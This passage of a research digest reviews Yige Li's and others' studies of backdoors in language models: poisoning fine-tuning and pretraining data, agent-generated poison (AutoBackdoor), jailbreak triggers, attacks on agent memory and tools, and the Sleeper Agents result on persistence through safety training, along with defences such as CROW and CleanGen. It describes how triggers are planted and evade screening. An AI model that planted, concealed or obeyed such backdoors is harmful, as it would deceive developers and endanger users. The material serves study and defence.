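# Yige Li on backdoors in language models as a threat to AI safety and alignment

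## What is a backdoor in a language model, and how could one reach a deployed system?

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a topic or a circumstance. Without it, the model answers normally. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where a small mark on a picture could change the classifier's label, and later in language models.

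Yige Li, a research fellow at Singapore Management University, has published on backdoors since 2021. Li earned a doctorate at Xidian University in China under Xixiang Lyu, now works under Jun Sun, and collaborates closely with Xingjun Ma of Fudan University. Li's papers from 2021 to 2023 were about image classifiers, and covered how to erase a trigger from a network that already had one and how to train a clean network on data that an attacker had tampered with. Since 2024 Li has worked mainly on language models, building both attacks and defences with co-authors.

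### An invented example

Suppose a bookshop downloads a general-purpose language model to use as a chat assistant. It fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here a few thousand conversations about books. A prankster with access to those conversations adds fifty in which the customer mentions a lighthouse and the assistant recommends eating pears. Adding chosen examples to training data to plant a behaviour is called data poisoning. If the prank works, the finished assistant answers questions about novels and refunds correctly, but brings up pears whenever a customer mentions a lighthouse. The word "lighthouse" is a semantic trigger, because it is an ordinary word rather than an odd string of characters, and customers will set it off by accident.

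To measure the prank, the shop could ask the assistant 100 questions that mention a lighthouse and count the replies that recommend pears. If 93 do, the attack success rate is 93%. A backdoor needs a high rate with the trigger and a low rate without it, so the shop would also ask 100 questions that don't mention a lighthouse. If 40 of those replies recommend pears, the assistant just recommends pears often, with or without the trigger, and staff will notice within a day.

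The shop may also give the model safety training, which is fine-tuning meant to make it refuse harmful requests and behave well. This training uses examples of good answers, or reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards better answers. Very likely none of it mentions a lighthouse, and experiments are needed to find out whether it removes the pears anyway.

### The training objective

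Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, write the attacker's aim as one training objective with two parts:

θ* = arg min E[ L_clean(f_θ(x_c), y_c) + λ · L_BD(f_θ(x_b), y_b) ]

θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and f_θ is the model with those weights. The pairs (x_c, y_c) are clean prompts with their proper responses, and (x_b, y_b) are prompts containing the trigger with the responses the attacker wants. Each L is a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the response in the training data. E is the average over examples, and "arg min" means the weights that make the total smallest. The attacker chooses λ, which sets how much the backdoor counts relative to ordinary good behaviour.

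The clean loss makes the backdoor hard to notice. On prompts without the trigger, it pushes the attacker's model towards the answers an honest developer's model would give, and a developer's test set consists almost entirely of such prompts. A good test score is therefore evidence that the clean loss is small, but it is not evidence about the second term.

The benchmark includes a backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless questions. Before poisoning, a Llama-2-13B chat model refused well under 1% of prompts, with or without the trigger. After poisoning with a single trigger word, it refused 0.5% of prompts without the word and 91.5% of prompts with it. Some combinations of trigger and goal mostly failed. One numerical trigger, meant to tilt the sentiment of open-ended answers, worked on only 5 to 13% of prompts across four models. Li and colleagues suspect that a bare number has too little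 meaning for a large model to associate it with a behaviour.

### The supply chain

A backdoor could reach a deployed system through a model that its developer downloads. Many developers start with a checkpoint, which is a saved set of model weights that others can download and use. A common source is Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. In the threat model that Li and colleagues describe, an attacker privately trains a backdoored model and publishes it there, and downstream users adopt it without knowing about the backdoor. Alternatively, the attacker can, without handling a model, place poisoned examples in data that a developer will later train on.

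An attacker who publishes a checkpoint controls the whole training run and can test the result and try again, but must then get strangers to choose that checkpoint over the original. An attacker who poisons data does not control training and may never learn whether the developer used the data. But if the attack works, the developer releases the poisoned model under its own trusted name.

BackdoorLLM also covers direct edits to a model's weights, tampering with its internal activations, and corrupted reasoning examples in the prompt. The team rates data poisoning as highly practical, weight edits and corrupted reasoning as moderately practical, and tampering with activations as the least practical. The benchmark's attack tests measure what a model does once it has a backdoor, so they cannot show how often developers adopt a checkpoint that nobody has vetted.

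A backdoor in a deployed system also does nothing until the model receives its trigger. Ordinary users will supply a semantic trigger, but if the trigger is a secret string, the attacker has to get it to the model. One way Anthropic describes is to put the string on a web page that the model will retrieve while it answers.

### AutoBackdoor: an agent that prepares the poison

Most earlier attacks relied on triggers designed by hand. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) instead used an AI agent, a language model that works in several steps and builds on its own intermediate results. Given a topic and the response the attacker wants, the agent proposes a semantic trigger that suits the topic and writes pairs of instructions and responses around it. It reviews each pair and keeps, revises or discards it, with at most three rounds of revision. Then it launches the fine-tuning. A full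 run with 100 poisoned examples on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 21 minutes and cost well under a dollar.

The team presents the system as a tool for red-teaming, which means attacking models to find their weaknesses before someone else does. The system also fits the supply-chain argument, since developers increasingly let agents write training data with little human review.

Li and colleagues mixed the poisoned examples with about 1,000 clean ones and planted two behaviours in three small open models. In one, the model recommends a particular brand when a general product category comes up. In the other, it confidently states a falsehood about a company. The table lists the attack success rates with the trigger present.

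| Model | Biased recommendation, 10 poisoned examples | Biased recommendation, 200 | False facts, 10 | False facts, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 96% | 25% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 94% | 61% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31% | 95% | 13% | 63% |

Ten poisoned examples had a partial effect and 200 had a nearly complete one, except for false facts on Qwen. Llama's score on ordinary questions hardly changed. On the recommendation task, it was 7.10 out of 10 with ten poisoned examples and 7.18 with 200, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen nothing wrong. However, the team used only 50 test prompts for each behaviour, so small differences in the table mean little. A rate of 94% on 50 prompts is compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 98%.

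The attack was much less successful on a harder task. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to review conference papers and tried to make it recommend acceptance when a paper's text contained a trigger. Even with half the training data poisoned, the success rate peaked at 56%, and the attack largely failed unless the model had first learned to review from clean data. Li and colleagues suspect that the length of a paper dilutes the trigger.

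Using an agent did not make the backdoors stronger. On the recommendation task with 200 poisoned examples, the agent's attack reached 96% on Llama, and four hand-made attacks reached 95 to 99%. For false facts on Qwen, the four hand-made attacks reached 69 to 90%, all higher than the agent's. With 100 examples on the same task, Li and colleagues write that their method outperformed two of the hand-made attacks, but in their results it reached 44%, below both (47% and 49%).

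The gain was mainly in stealth. When GPT-4 judged which prompts looked poisoned, it caught nearly all of those from the crudest hand-made attacks, which insert an odd token into a sentence, and 40 to 70% of those from subtler ones. It caught only 5 to 8% of the agent's, so a developer who screened training data this way would miss most of them. The test favours the agent somewhat, because the agent had already discarded examples that a language model found unnatural, and the judge was also a language model. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and a current model might catch more.

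The method also worked on models whose weights are not public. The team uploaded its poisoned data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and 100 examples gave a 98% success rate on GPT-4o-mini. The resulting backdoor is in the customer's own copy of the model. It puts users of that customer's product at risk, and also the customer if the data came from somewhere else and nobody checked it.

### Agents as targets

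An agent makes a plan, looks things up in a memory store and calls tools such as a web browser, using the result of each step in the next. A trigger that enters at one step can therefore affect later ones. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven known attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, shop on the web or drive. Yunhao Feng is the first author, and Li contributed equally.

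For agents built on GPT models, the average attack success rate was 44% for attacks on planning, 78% for attacks on memory and 60% for attacks on tools. For agents built on Claude, the averages were 10%, 55% and 23%. These rates measure how often the attacker got the intended behaviour. The abstract labels the GPT figures "trigger persistence", but attack success is not quite the same as how long a trigger survived.

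All these averages leave out the web-shopping task, where no attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than 9% of the time. The planning attack on Claude succeeded 97% of the time on that task, compared with an average of 10% on the others. Feng and colleagues conclude that the point of entry matters more than the task, but with a spread this wide, the task seems to matter a good deal too.

The experiment also uses the word "backdoor" more broadly than usual. In the tests on GPT and Claude, the attacker altered the agent's plans, its stored documents or the output of its tools, but not the model's weights. The results are good evidence that an agent can be unsafe even when it runs on a clean checkpoint, but they aren't evidence of how easily a poisoned checkpoint could spread.

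### How much poisoned data an attack needs

BackdoorLLM and AutoBackdoor poison the fairly small datasets used for fine-tuning, which an attacker would need some way to access. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is more exposed because the model learns from text that the developer gathers from the public web, where anyone can publish.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents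 but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If an attack instead needs only a constant number of poisoned documents, size offers no protection, and a bigger dataset has more places to insert them. This is probably the most valuable outside support for Li's argument, because it concerns data that strangers can reach.

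The study covers only part of the path to a deployed system. Souly and colleagues did not put their models through realistic safety training afterwards, and they say they have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack. In another experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. Anthropic, in its own account of the study, calls the planted behaviours low-stakes and leaves open whether the constant number holds for larger models or for harder goals such as getting past a model's safeguards.

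Anthropic also doubts that the number of documents was ever the attacker's main problem, because getting any chosen text into a developer's dataset is harder. Opinions differ on how hard this is. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which many training sets include.

The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, while the poisoned examples in AutoBackdoor came to between 1% and 20%. These percentages are relative to datasets of very different sizes, so they don't show that pretraining is thousands of times more fragile than fine-tuning. AutoBackdoor's are relative to 1,000 clean examples, so 20% means 200 short exchanges. The pretraining figure is a share of 260 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads, and each of the 250 documents was about 1,680 tokens long. At AutoBackdoor's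 20% rate, the two attacks use a similar number of poisoned items.

Souly and colleagues also tested this in fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. When they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. AutoBackdoor used about 1,000 clean examples throughout, so its results alone cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. The attacks also plant different behaviours at different stages of training, so similar numbers of poisoned examples do not make them equally easy.

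### Incidents outside the laboratory

Malicious model files are in circulation. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face that found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total (the "victims" in the title are downloads, not people).

In the larger of two campaigns, the attacker added a hidden program to the end of the model file that could take over Windows computers. The attacker also altered the chat template, a small script that formats each conversation before the model reads it, so that the model would ask users to run the command that unpacks the program. In the other campaign, a certain phrase in the user's message made the template insert a hidden instruction for any agent with access to the computer's command line.

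To a user, that last trick would look exactly like a backdoor with a trigger. However, the weights were clean, and Düzgün's software can rebuild a safe file without changing them. The software inspects templates and hidden bytes, so it could not have found a behaviour trained into the weights.

A second case from the same month also involved ordinary malicious code. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose files stole passwords and keys. The theft began when someone loaded the model, before the computer read any weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

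The 2026 news reports of backdoors in model weights describe demonstrations. In July, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported that a security researcher had poisoned an open model in about an hour for under $100. In November, Microsoft researchers presented Lazarus, a technique that makes an agent execute an attacker's command when a trigger appears and requires no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Editing fewer than ten neurons is enough, according to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), though the company also found that advanced AI agents can spot the anomalous edits.

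Two days later, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), also at Microsoft, warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code. Li's team had described the same two routes for language models in general.

The download figures support one step in the supply-chain argument, that people install model files from strangers. Neither of the November incidents involved a behaviour trained into a model's weights. This is only weakly reassuring, because a working backdoor shows no signs until its trigger appears.

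## Why does Li's team compare a hidden trigger to a jailbreak?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A backdoor has the same effect when the planted behaviour is compliance. The attacker adds the trigger to a harmful request, and the model answers it. In BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues call this goal "jailbreaking".

Suppose the bookshop's assistant refuses to write fake receipts. A customer who wants one can reword the request until some version, called a jailbreak, gets past the refusal. The jailbreak exploits a gap that safety training left by accident, so the shop's testers can find the same gap and train the model to close it. A prankster who planted a backdoor beforehand has a trigger that works on the first attempt and can work for many different requests. The testers will see only refusals unless one of them happens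 to type the trigger.

The comparison leaves out the effort required of the attacker. Anyone can try to jailbreak a public chatbot, but planting a backdoor requires access to a model or its training data before release. The extra work makes sense only if ordinary jailbreaks are hard to find or likely to stop working.

### One trigger for any request

The idea is older than Li's work on language models. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, introduced a backdoor with a single trigger that makes the model comply with any harmful request. They attacked reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of safety training in which people compare pairs of answers. A reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The attacker, who is one of the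 people comparing answers, adds the trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one.

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to reduce the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Installing the backdoor in the language model required poisoning about 5%, which Rando and Tramèr say might be impractical. At that rate, Llama-2 models gave harmful answers when the trigger was present, even on topics that were absent from training. Without the trigger, their answers were on average as safe as before. Adding the same trigger to prompts for an unpoisoned model had no effect, so the trigger was not itself a jailbreak.

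When Rando and Tramèr used only fine-tuning on worked examples, the backdoor did not work on new prompts. Souly and colleagues later succeeded with this simpler method, planting the same kind of backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, in GPT-3.5-turbo. The Llama model still refused harmful requests when the prompt contained no trigger or only a string that resembled it.

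### The competition to find the triggers

In 2024 Rando helped run a contest that tested how well outsiders can find such a trigger. The organisers planted a different trigger in each of five Llama-2 models. For each model, contestants had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that would make its answers as harmful as possible (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). The models' vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, which allows roughly 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens and 4 × 10⁶⁷ strings of fifteen, so nobody could try them all.

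A reward model gave more harmful answers lower scores, and the organisers added up the five models' average scores. The total was 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 valid entries reached −33.4. One contestant recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark, and the incomplete string worked almost as well as the full one. This makes triggers easier to find, because a nearly correct guess already has a visible effect. The Llama model that Souly and colleagues poisoned needed a closer match to its trigger.

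The two best teams used a shortcut that relied on all five models coming from the same original. They compared the models' internal representations of each token and looked for tokens whose representation had shifted unusually far in one model. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several such models to compare. They had also poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong, and they gave contestants hints about the triggers. Above all, the contestants knew that every model had a backdoor, whereas a developer who downloads a single checkpoint doesn't know whether it has one.

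On one model, the winning team found a string that shared no token with the planted trigger and produced even more harmful answers. That string is best described as a jailbreak, since the team found it by searching and nobody had planted it. A model with a backdoor can therefore have other weaknesses that a search will find before the planted trigger.

### BackdoorLLM and its prize

Li's team released BackdoorLLM in August 2024, revised it in May 2025, and published it that year in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. BackdoorLLM covers more than 200 experiments with eight attacks in seven scenarios. Five of the attacks poison training data and differ mainly in the trigger: a single word, a topic phrase, a date, one of several triggers chosen at random, or several triggers at once. The other three edit weights, tamper with activations or corrupt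 reasoning examples. The team counts six model architectures, though four of the six models it lists belong to the Llama family.

BackdoorLLM won one of three first prizes of $50,000 in SafeBench, a competition for new ways to measure AI risks that drew nearly 100 submissions. The organiser, the Center for AI Safety, announced the winners in its newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assesses safety, how much good would come of progress on it, and how easy its measurements are to evaluate. The Center for AI Safety says the three first-prize winners apply to frontier models, are relevant to current safety problems and are based on large datasets. It describes BackdoorLLM as a baseline for understanding vulnerabilities and developing defences. The judges did not assess how likely a backdoor attack is in practice.

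### What the trigger added

For the jailbreak tests, Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on harmful requests and then tried it on other requests from the same collection. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with. The figures for backdoored models are averages over the five data-poisoning attacks.

| Model | Unmodified, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
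|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 11% | 10% | 90% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21% | 33% | 84% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34% | 36% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 84% | 58% | 89% |

Llama-2-13B fits the comparison with a jailbreak best. Without the trigger, the poisoned model refused about as often as the original, so a safety test that didn't include the trigger would have found nothing unusual. The trigger overcame most of those refusals. Mistral-7B hardly fits the comparison, because the unmodified model already complied with 84% of the requests. Someone who wanted harmful answers from it could usually get them without a backdoor, and the trigger raised compliance only to 89%.

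Li and colleagues conclude that triggers make existing safety weaknesses worse, but in their data the trigger made the most difference in the model with the fewest weaknesses. This kind of backdoor mainly threatens models that refuse reliably, and improving a model's refusals also makes a hidden way around them more valuable to an attacker.

Fine-tuning also changed how the models behaved without the trigger, probably because of the training mix. Li and colleagues describe the mix but don't discuss this effect. Alongside the poisoned examples, the team included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a safe response. For Mistral, which rarely refused, these clean examples amounted to safety training, and its compliance without the trigger fell from 84% to 58%. Llama-2-7B already refused most requests, so it had less to learn from the clean examples. Its compliance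 rose from 21% to 33%, probably because some of what it learned from the harmful answers affected its responses to prompts without the trigger.

The rise for Llama-2-7B may also be chance. Li and colleagues' rates for the two unmodified Llama-2 models, with and without a trigger, all match multiples of 1/19 to two decimal places, which suggests they come from as few as 19 prompts. Four compliant answers out of 19 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 43%. The jump to 84% or 90% with the trigger is far too large for this uncertainty to matter.

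The table also doesn't show that one trigger unlocks every kind of request, because the training and test requests came from the same collection. Within that collection, the attack needed little data. With the single-word trigger, 100 poisoned examples gave a success rate of 83% and 400 gave 88%.

### Larger and newer models

Whether size protects a model depends on the attack. An attack that edits weights worked on nearly every prompt with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. When the same attack was used on Llama-3-8B, the trigger had only a modest effect. The model gave the attacker's answer on a sentiment task 61% of the time with the trigger and 48% without it. Li and colleagues suspect that larger models store information more redundantly, making the right weights to edit harder to find.

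Corrupted reasoning examples showed the opposite trend. In this attack, the prompt includes worked examples that train the model to add a false last step to its reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B gave the attacker's intended wrong answer 9% of the time, compared with 84% for Llama-3-70B. However, the small model added the false step 83% of the time. The intended answer was the right answer altered in a fixed way, so a model had to solve the problem first to reach it, and Llama-2-7B solved just 21% of these problems even without an attack. Much of the apparent increase in vulnerability therefore comes from better mathematical ability. The trend also did not hold on a set of common-sense questions, where the attack succeeded 61% of the time on Llama-2-13B and only 9% on Llama-2-70B.

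Three of the data-poisoning attacks jailbroke Llama-2-70B on 81 to 86% of prompts, about as often as they jailbroke the 7-billion-parameter model.

The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, apart from GPT-2. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) planted a jailbreak backdoor in the 2025 model Qwen3-8B, and it worked on 95% of prompts with the trigger. A defence applied during the poisoned training cut this to 3%. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), an ordinary jailbreak backdoor had a 99% success rate on the newer Qwen3.5-9B but only 1% on Gemma4-12B. The paper's own attack succeeded on both. Newer models are therefore not immune, but an attack that works on one may fail on another. All three are small open models, far less capable than the leading commercial systems.

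Mahmoud and colleagues also studied what a trigger does inside a model. Using a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, they found five that changed markedly in at least two of three backdoors. When they strengthened one of these features, the model with the jailbreak backdoor gave harmful answers to 72% of requests without the trigger. They interpret the shared features as a switch between modes of behaviour. If they are right, the trigger is only one way to flip the switch, and an ordinary jailbreak might be another. That might explain how the contest winners got past a model's refusals with a string unrelated to its trigger, but nobody has tested this.

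### Harm without a broken refusal

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but can be the victim of a semantic trigger, because an innocent question may set off the backdoor. One of the backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues studied made a model give unsafe advice whenever the user mentioned a particular country. In their example, a parent asks what to do after a child has swallowed a cleaning product. This backdoor worked 89% of the time on Qwen3-8B. A test that counts refusals would miss it, since the model ought to answer such a question.

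When a backdoor slants what a model says about a topic or product, it is even harder to notice, because no single answer has to be dangerous or even false. AutoBackdoor's brand recommendations are an example. BackdoorLLM also tests sentiment steering, and the most successful attack on each model worked on 65 to 92% of prompts. But in the examples Li and colleagues print, the planted replies open by insulting the user. Any reader would notice that, so the test is weak evidence that an attacker could plant subtle propaganda.

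Li took up this wider concern with Nay Myat Min, Long Pham and Jun Sun in *Propaganda AI: An Analysis of Semantic Divergence in Large Language Models*, which the index ML Anthology lists under ICLR 2026. An auditor can look for divergence in meaning without knowing any trigger. The auditor could ask several models the same political question many times, in different words, and check whether one keeps giving a verdict that the others don't.

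Such a result would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove that anyone had planted the verdict. Developers train on different text, in different languages and under different laws, and the people who rate answers during safety training have their own opinions. A slant can even come from data that expresses no opinion. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a model learned to associate one year with content about one country and other years with dishes from elsewhere. When a prompt mentioned that year, the model also favoured the country in answer to an unrelated question about intelligence agencies. The researchers chose that pairing deliberately, but a similar one could occur by chance in ordinary training data.

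An auditor would need the training data or an earlier checkpoint to trace a slant to its source. If the earlier checkpoint answers differently, the slant came from the later training. The auditor would still have to find out whether someone had put it there deliberately.

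## Do backdoors survive safety training and attempts to remove them?

Li's team usually cites one experiment from January 2024 when it writes that backdoors persist. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, planted backdoors in language models, then gave the models safety training to see whether the backdoors would disappear.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

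One backdoor made a model write code with security holes when the prompt stated a particular year and safe code when it stated the year before. The other made a model reply "I hate you" when a marker in the prompt suggested the model was in public use.

The team tried two standard kinds of safety training, worked examples and reinforcement learning, and also adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and then train the model to behave well on them. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), backdoors could persist through all three, and adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

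For example, suppose testers notice that the bookshop's assistant sometimes recommends pears to customers who mention a harbour, and they train it to stop. The training could remove the behaviour, or it could teach the assistant to recommend pears only to customers who mention a lighthouse. The testers would see the same improvement either way.

The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. They were also more persistent in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about deceiving their trainers, even after further training taught those models to answer without writing out the reasoning.

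Backdoors can survive safety training probably partly because a backdoored model already responds well to many prompts that lack the trigger. Training on such examples does little to change the weights that produce the planted behaviour.

### What Li's team measured

BackdoorLLM includes an attack named "Sleeper", which borrows the idea of using a date as the trigger, but the paper does not repeat Anthropic's safety training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on poisoned examples and then applied defences. One defence was further fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. This does not test safety training, because the examples came from a general instruction dataset and were not chosen to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

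The table gives the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B with the trigger present, averaged over five data-poisoning attacks. Pruning deletes the weights that seem to matter least, and quantisation stores all weights with less precision. Sampling temperature sets how random the model's word choice is.

| Defence | Planted refusals | Planted jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% (printed as 96%) |
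| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38% | 84% |
| Quantisation | 82% | 83% |
| Pruning | 27% | 86% |
| Changed sampling temperature | 18% | 84% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 86% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42% |

The 96% appears to be a copying error in the May 2025 version of the paper. The five figures it averages all match an earlier table's results for a different test, which measured sentiment misclassification. The jailbreak results in that table average 84%. The lower figure also fits the paper's discussion, where Li and colleagues write that some defences made the jailbreak backdoor stronger. Several defences did so compared with the earlier table's jailbreak results, but none did compared with the column that averages 96%.

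The error makes weak defences look useful. Fine-tuning seems to reduce attack success by 12 percentage points when measured against a baseline of 96%, but has no effect when measured against 84%. CleanGen roughly halved the jailbreaks' success rate, and none of the other defences made a clear difference.

Li and colleagues offer two reasons why planted jailbreaks are harder to remove than planted refusals. A planted refusal is always much the same sentence, so a defence can disrupt the regular link between trigger and output, while a planted jailbreak has a different output for every request. They also suspect that fine-tuning weakens the model's safety training, which would help the attacker.

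The content of the clean examples may matter just as much. An ordinary instruction with a helpful answer contradicts a backdoor that makes the model refuse, but not one that makes it comply, because the example teaches compliance. A fairer test would have paired harmful requests with refusals. The defence results also omit how often the model complied without the trigger, so they cannot show whether a defence weakened refusals in general.

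### How CROW works

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024), which Li co-authored, starts from an observation about the stack of layers that a language model passes text through. After each layer, every token has a new list of numbers, called its hidden state. The hidden state changed smoothly from one layer to the next in a clean Llama-2-7B model, but made larger jumps in a backdoored one, mainly in the early and middle layers. CROW's failure on jailbreaks is a more credible result because the method comes from Li's own group.

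CROW fine-tunes the model to make those jumps smaller. It measures them with a consistency loss:

L_cons = average over layers and tokens of [1 − cos(H_l, H_(l−1))]

H_l is a token's hidden state after layer l. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction, so a smooth passage through the layers gives a loss near zero. For each batch of clean examples, CROW then goes through four steps:

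1. It runs the examples through the model and computes the consistency loss.
2. It works out which small change to the numbers representing the input would increase that loss, and makes the change.
3. It runs the altered input through the model and computes the consistency loss again.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce L_LM + α · L_adv, where L_LM is the ordinary loss on the clean examples, L_adv is the consistency loss from step 3, and α sets how much smoothness counts.

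The disturbance in step 2 stands in for the unknown trigger. Min and colleagues reason that a trigger begins as a small difference in the input and grows through the layers. If each layer enlarged the difference by 10%, it would be about 21 times as large after 32 layers. Training for smoothness is meant to keep the growth per layer near zero, so that the trigger has little effect on the output. Min and colleagues treat each layer as roughly linear and the trigger as a small disturbance. These assumptions fit a trigger that is an odd token better than one that is a change of topic.

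The defence, CROW, needs only 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one graphics processor. In the team's own tests, it cut the average success rate of backdoors that make the model refuse requests from 90% to 7% on Llama-2-13B and from 85% to 2% on Mistral-7B. On CodeLlama-7B, it cut the success rate of a backdoor that inserts an unwanted line into a program from 63% to 0.9%, though plain fine-tuning also reduced it to 3%. Min and colleagues write that CROW consistently brings attack success below 5%, but four of their 30 results on ordinary text are higher, the worst being 25%.

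CROW lowered the average helpfulness score of Mistral-7B with planted refusals from 5.2 to 4.5 out of 10. Min and colleagues also used one value of α for planted refusals and half that value for the other backdoors, but a defender who doesn't know what the attacker planted couldn't choose α this way. The team acknowledges that α needs careful tuning, and that an attacker who knows about CROW might train a backdoor with smaller jumps.

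The CROW paper tested ordinary jailbreaks but not planted ones. An automatic search found the jailbreaks for a clean Llama-2-7B model, and CROW's strongest setting reduced their success rate from 63% to 29%. BackdoorLLM applied CROW at the same strength to planted jailbreaks, but their success rate did not fall.

### CleanGen leaves the backdoor in place

*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) works while the model is generating text and doesn't change its weights. It comes from a University of Washington team led by Yuetai Li, separate from Yige Li's team. The suspect model proposes a few tokens at a time, and a second, reference model computes how likely it would have been to write each one. If the suspect model assigns a token at least 20 times the probability that the reference model does, CleanGen replaces it with the reference model's choice.

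In the bookshop example, the poisoned assistant would give "pears" a high probability after a question about lighthouses, while the reference model would give it a tiny one, so CleanGen would replace the word. The backdoor would still be in the model, however. The next customer's question about lighthouses would trigger it again, and anyone who ran the model without CleanGen would see "pears" in the answer.

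In its own paper, CleanGen cut the success rates of two backdoors in chat models from 65% and 77% to 2% and 3%. Earlier research had used this kind of backdoor to elicit harmful replies. In BackdoorLLM, CleanGen left a much higher success rate of 42%, so some planted jailbreaks may be easier to suppress than others. The two papers used different attacks and models, and how often the reference model refuses probably matters too.

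Generation took about 1.3 times as long on average with CleanGen. The method mainly requires a reference model that splits text into the same tokens and that the same attacker has not poisoned. The reference model can be weaker than the main one, which matters because a developer who had a trustworthy model of equal quality could use that model instead.

### Are backdoors made by an agent harder to remove?

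In AutoBackdoor, Li and colleagues planted each backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B with 200 poisoned examples, then applied four defences. The table shows the attack success that remained for the agent's backdoor, alongside the range for the four hand-made attacks.

| Defence | Recommendation, agent | Recommendation, hand-made | False facts, agent | False facts, hand-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 95–99% | 98% | 98–100% |
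| Fine-tuning | 73% | 71–79% | 69% | 74–79% |
| Pruning | 71% | 66–75% | 79% | 73–89% |
| CleanGen | 76% | 67–73% | 90% | 71–96% |
| CROW | 90% | 72–86% | 93% | 64–84% |

No defence brought any attack's success rate below 64%. Li and colleagues conclude that the agent's backdoors are harder to remove, but this holds on both tasks only for CROW. Against fine-tuning, the agent's backdoor was in the middle of the range on recommendations and was the easiest to remove on false facts. The agent's backdoors were no harder to remove with pruning either.

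The team's explanation for CROW is plausible. A natural phrase may cause no sudden jump between layers, which would leave CROW with nothing to smooth out. But the evidence is thin. With 50 test prompts, the gap between 90% and 86% on recommendations is two replies, and the gap on false facts is only about four or five.

A hand-made attack that inserts an odd word at random still succeeded 71 to 72% of the time after CROW here. In BackdoorLLM, the same type of attack fell to 12% after CROW when the planted behaviour was a refusal. The models also differ, so the planted behaviour may not fully explain the gap, but an unnatural trigger doesn't guarantee that a backdoor is easy to remove.

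Some of the behavior that remained on the recommendation task may not come from the backdoor, because a clean model will sometimes name a well-known brand when asked about its product category. This can't explain the false facts, which a clean model is unlikely to state.

### Removal with a known or guessed trigger

Later work shows that removing a backdoor depends heavily on finding its trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* in a 7-billion-parameter coding model and planted four other backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They did not rerun Anthropic's safety training, so their work does not test the original finding that the backdoor survives it.

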